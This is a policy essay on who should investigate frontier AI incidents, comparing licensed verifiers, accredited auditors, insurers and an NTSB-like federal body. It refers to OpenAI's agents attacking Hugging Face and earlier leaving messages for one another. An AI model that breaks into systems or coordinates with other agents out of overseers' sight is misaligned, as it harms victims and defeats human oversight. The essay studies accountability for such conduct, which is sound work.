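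California passed two more laws in September 2026. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to designate "independent verification organizations" by 1 January 2028 to assess the risks of new frontier models (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). AB 1405 requires the agency to set up a registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit", which Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A developer that hired someone to explain a break-in could probably still choose an unregistered investigator, because no state law requires such an investigation.

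### The White House Accord

President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is his administration's term for AI in general. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the companies agreed to four layers of protection: controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to receive everyone's reports. The Accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

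In December the six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, agreed dates with the administration's AI task force. Each will hire an external auditor by 31 December and have minimum internal standards for its safety controls by 31 January 2027. A company can therefore choose its auditor a month before it has to settle the standards the auditor will check. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

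Each company chooses its own auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord does not define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She describes a firm that accepts a narrow scope, tests the controls and issues a favourable report, which customers then mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. Her company sells accredited AI assessments and could gain business from stricter rules on who qualifies, but the gap she describes is real. The Accord accepts an "auditor or evaluator", and OpenAI has already said that its four embedded assessors meet its commitments.

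Another auditor made a similar complaint in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), arguing that rules would protect careful auditors from competitors who charge less by doing less work. In Gujarat, the plants usually paid auditors less than an honest audit cost.

Even a strict auditor might have no role after an incident. Under the Accord, the auditor assesses a company's controls and reports to its board. If an agent broke into a hospital's computers, the company could still decide whether outsiders examined the transcripts.

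### Four designs

Legislators and researchers have proposed four main ways to reduce the developer's influence. Two would have a government approve auditors, one would rely on insurers, and one would create a public investigator. The table shows who would probably control each of the five points of influence under each proposal. Some entries are uncertain because the proposals leave details open.

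| Design | Choice of investigator | Payment | Scope | Evidence | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed verifiers | Developer, from a government list | Developer | Licence terms and developer | Developer | Licence terms and developer |
| Auditors accredited by the Commerce Department | Probably developer, from a government list | Probably developer | Statute and developer | Developer | Unsettled |
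| Insurers | Insurer | Insurer, out of the developer's premiums | Insurer | Developer, but the insurer can refuse to pay | Insurer and developer |
| Federal investigative body | Agency | Taxpayers | Agency, within limits set by statute | Agency can compel copies | Agency, with protection for secrets |

### Verifiers licensed by government

Under this design, the government sets safety outcomes and licenses private organisations to check whether developers achieve them. These verifiers compete for developers' business and write the detailed technical standards. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea as "regulatory markets". The policy writer Dean Ball proposed a version that he compares to bank supervision, and the nonprofit Fathom turned it into model legislation. They mainly argue that legislators understand AI less well than developers do and that fixed rules go out of date,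 while private verifiers can keep up.

Several governments have taken up the idea. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* reports that Connecticut has enacted a pilot scheme in which its consumer protection department may approve up to five verifiers. A developer with a verifier's certificate would have an advantage in court but could still lose. Virginia has ordered a study. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, who would audit the developers' risk management and report to federal overseers.

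AI Frontiers objects that developers would usually choose and pay the verifiers, so verifiers would have a reason to be lenient to win customers. Supporters can reply that a lenient verifier would risk losing its licence, and with it all its customers. The Gujarat experiment suggests that this threat is too weak by itself, since auditors there filed false reports even though the regulator could disqualify them. The threat would be stronger if the government regularly had a second verifier repeat part of the work.

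The government could meet most of the objection by keeping the licences but assigning the verifiers itself and collecting the fees in a central fund. The verifiers could still compete to write better standards, but they would have less reason to compete by being lenient.

Desai warns that an expensive process would shut out small developers, and wants requirements to match the risk. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed California's two laws because they could create a separate state regime while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both laws. A federal law could address the trade group's complaint, but would not by itself stop developers from choosing their own verifiers.

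Licensing would mainly affect scope. If every licence required the verifier to review all serious incidents from the past year, a developer could not limit the review to one week in July. But the developer would still hold the transcripts, and a verifier that came once a year might arrive after the developer had deleted them.

### Auditors accredited by the Commerce Department

Two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, six House members from both parties proposed independent security audits for the most powerful models. According to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026), the US Department of Commerce would accredit the auditors and appoint a new official to oversee AI security. The proposal may be the FRONTIER Act, since a bipartisan group introduced that bill in the House the same month.

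Accreditation would work much like OSHA's recognition of testing laboratories. The department would check an auditor's competence and independence once, instead of leaving each developer's customers to judge them. It could refuse an auditor that a developer partly owned, and require a new auditor to obtain the previous one's report. The bill would also require developers to undergo audits.

The developer would probably still choose and pay the investigator, as manufacturers do with recognised laboratories. The department would also need standards before it could accredit anyone. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly argues that the third-party audits and other main requirements in OpenAI's proposed federal framework depend on earlier steps that the proposal does not spell out.

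Expertise is scarce too. If the department set strict requirements, it might accredit only METR and a few others, most of which already work with developers. If the requirements were loose, it could approve firms that know how to check a company's paperwork but have never read an agent's transcript. Desai thinks the work needs both skills. The department could accredit mixed teams, or limit an organisation's accreditation to particular tasks, as laboratory accreditors do. More organisations would probably train people for the work if the law guaranteed demand for it.

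An auditor that needed the department's approval to stay in business might also hesitate to contradict it in a dispute with a developer. On 12 June 2026, for example, the department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its two most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Perez notes that the government pointed to a way of bypassing the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific national security finding. Congress could reduce the risk that auditors would defer to the department by requiring it to publish its reasons for withdrawing accreditation and by letting the auditor appeal to a court.

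The House bill on audits came with a separate proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security intervene when a model takes a risky action its developer did not intend. Neither proposal is designed to explain an incident. A shutdown could destroy evidence if the developer wiped the servers to comply, so a shutdown order should also require the developer to preserve the model and its logs.

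### Insurers with their own money at risk

AI Frontiers proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer would have to pay for the harm an AI system caused, up to the policy limit, so it would lose money if it underestimated the risk. The same incentive led the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, to inspect the boilers it insured, because it had to pay when they exploded.

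Suppose a policy pays up to $100 million, and the developer has a 3 per cent chance each year of an incident that uses up the whole amount. The insurer would pay out $3 million a year on average. If a lenient inspector puts the chance at 1 per cent, the insurer may set the premium to cover only $1 million a year. It would then lose $2 million a year on average, whereas a verifier that made the same mistake would still collect its fee.

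The insurer would choose and pay the inspectors and decide what they examined. The developer would keep the evidence, but the insurer could refuse to cover a developer that deleted its logs after 30 days. Such a condition could improve record-keeping sooner than a new law, since an insurer can change its terms when a policy is renewed.

Insurers have less incentive to investigate the worst incidents. If an agent caused $10 billion of damage, an insurer with a $100 million limit would bear only 1 per cent of it and would have little financial reason to study the rest. Insurers also have too few past incidents to estimate the risk well. In January 2026 the insurance data company Verisk introduced standard wording that lets US insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies, so some may not want to cover it. Supporters could reply that governments already have ways to divide the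 cost of extreme risks. In the United States, each nuclear reactor's owner buys private insurance against accidents, and all the owners share losses above that amount, up to a legal limit. AI developers could share losses in a similar way, which would give each of them a reason to want the others' incidents investigated properly.

But an insurer's interests change after an incident. Beforehand, it wants to know the true risk. Afterwards, it may have to pay, so it would benefit from a finding that the policy did not cover the harm, for example because the developer's staff had knowingly ignored a warning. The developer would prefer a finding that the incident was an accident. Each could hire its own expert, which would restore some of the scrutiny found in lawsuits. But if both would save money by blaming the victim's poor security, neither would have a reason to dispute that finding.

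Insurers also have little reason to publish what they learn. A detailed report could help injured people sue the developer, and the insurer would have to pay those claims. A law could require insurers to send their findings to a regulator, but it would also need to stop developers and insurers from routing every investigation through their lawyers and claiming privilege.

### A federal investigative body

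Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want Congress to create a body modelled on the NTSB. Common Dreams reports that it could compel documents and testimony, examine AI systems with its own staff, and bring in outside experts such as METR. They argue that no existing agency has both the legal mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts of the Hugging Face attack.

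Such a body would choose its own investigators and pay them from public funds. If it could also order developers to preserve evidence, a developer could no longer end an investigation by withdrawing an invitation or deleting a transcript on schedule. Developers would still create the original records, so the body would need logging rules that applied before any incident.

Arnold and Llerena would limit the investigating body to protect developers. It could open an investigation only after a defined trigger and would have to confine the investigation to that incident. They would also give a single agency priority so that a developer did not face several investigations at once, and they suggest that Congress could legally protect some confidential information.

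The limit on scope needs careful wording. OpenAI's agents began leaving messages for one another in May, two months before they attacked Hugging Face. If the statute defined the incident as the attack itself, the federal investigators could have faced the same gap as METR. Congress could instead let the body follow the causes as far back as the evidence leads, and bar it only from starting unrelated inquiries.

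Developers may fear that a public body would leak or publish trade secrets such as their training methods. An agency holding these secrets would attract hackers, but it could reduce the risk by inspecting the most sensitive material on the developer's premises, as NASA did with Toyota's code. Like the NTSB, it could also notify a company before publishing its secrets, while keeping the final decision on publication.

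A body that developers can't influence may still depend on politicians. In May 2025 Trump removed Alvin Brown from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) before his term ended. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that some of the biggest individual donations to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump political committee, came in 2025 from people who run or invest in AI companies. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave it $25 million. An agency whose leaders the president can remove at will could be lenient with the president's friends and harsh with critics, though none of this shows that a donor has influenced an investigation.

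Fixed terms, limits on each party's share of the seats and early publication of the facts would help. Early publication would at least let outsiders compare the evidence with the conclusions, as they could when the NTSB's members reordered the causes its staff had proposed. Publication matters because governments can be as secretive as developers. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to release the administration's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, and another group, Protect Democracy, sued to obtain it.

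The administration seems unlikely to create a strong body soon. In its national policy framework for AI, the White House (2026) opposed new regulatory bodies and wanted federal law to override state AI laws. Trump has said he is considering a ten-person board to police AI safety but has not said who would serve on it.

Congress can investigate without a new agency. In September Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack ahead of a planned subcommittee investigation. LaCasse reports that House Democrats were preparing to set up a select committee on AI, with subpoena power, if they won the chamber, which they did in November. A committee could compel OpenAI to hand over the pre-July messages that METR never saw. But its members are politicians, it would have to borrow technical staff, and its work could end with the next election.

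### The effect on voluntary disclosure

Compulsory investigations could make developers less willing to look for incidents. Anthropic searched its archive for further break-ins without being told to, and published what it found. Another developer might search less thoroughly if every discovery led to an investigation and gave claimants evidence for a lawsuit.

Aviation has reduced this problem by protecting some disclosures but not others. Pilots can report their mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA generally won't impose a penalty for it, though accidents and crimes are not covered. An AI law could similarly protect a developer that promptly reported a near miss, while still requiring an investigation of any successful break-in. To discourage developers from staying silent, it could also punish concealing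 an incident more heavily than the incident itself.

Voluntary disclosure is also less generous than it looks when a victim has already made the attack public, because the developer then has a strong reason to explain itself even if an investigation will follow. Hugging Face announced its break-in four days before OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

### Disciplining individual investigators

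None of the four designs clearly creates a professional body that could punish an individual AI investigator for a biased report. A government could revoke a verifier's licence or an auditor's accreditation, but that would normally penalise the organisation. The person who softened the report could move to another organisation. An insurer or a federal agency could dismiss an employee but could not stop that person from working for a developer the following month.

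California's registry comes closest to an engineering licensing board, because auditors will have to be on it to sell covered audits in the state. It would work much like such a board if the agency heard complaints and removed people who had misled readers. But the registry need not exist until 2029, a registered "person" can legally be a company rather than an individual, and the registry will probably not cover most incident investigations.

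Financial auditing offers a fuller model. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002. The board inspects audit firms and can fine individual accountants or bar them from working for the firms it oversees. Listed companies and brokers fund it through a compulsory fee, so no single company can threaten its income. But the companies still choose and pay their own auditors, and the board checks only some audits. A similar board for AI would have to define misconduct in a field with few agreed methods. It could start with acts that are easy to prove, such as hiding a payment from the developer, omitting a known gap in the evidence or denying that the developer had asked for a change.
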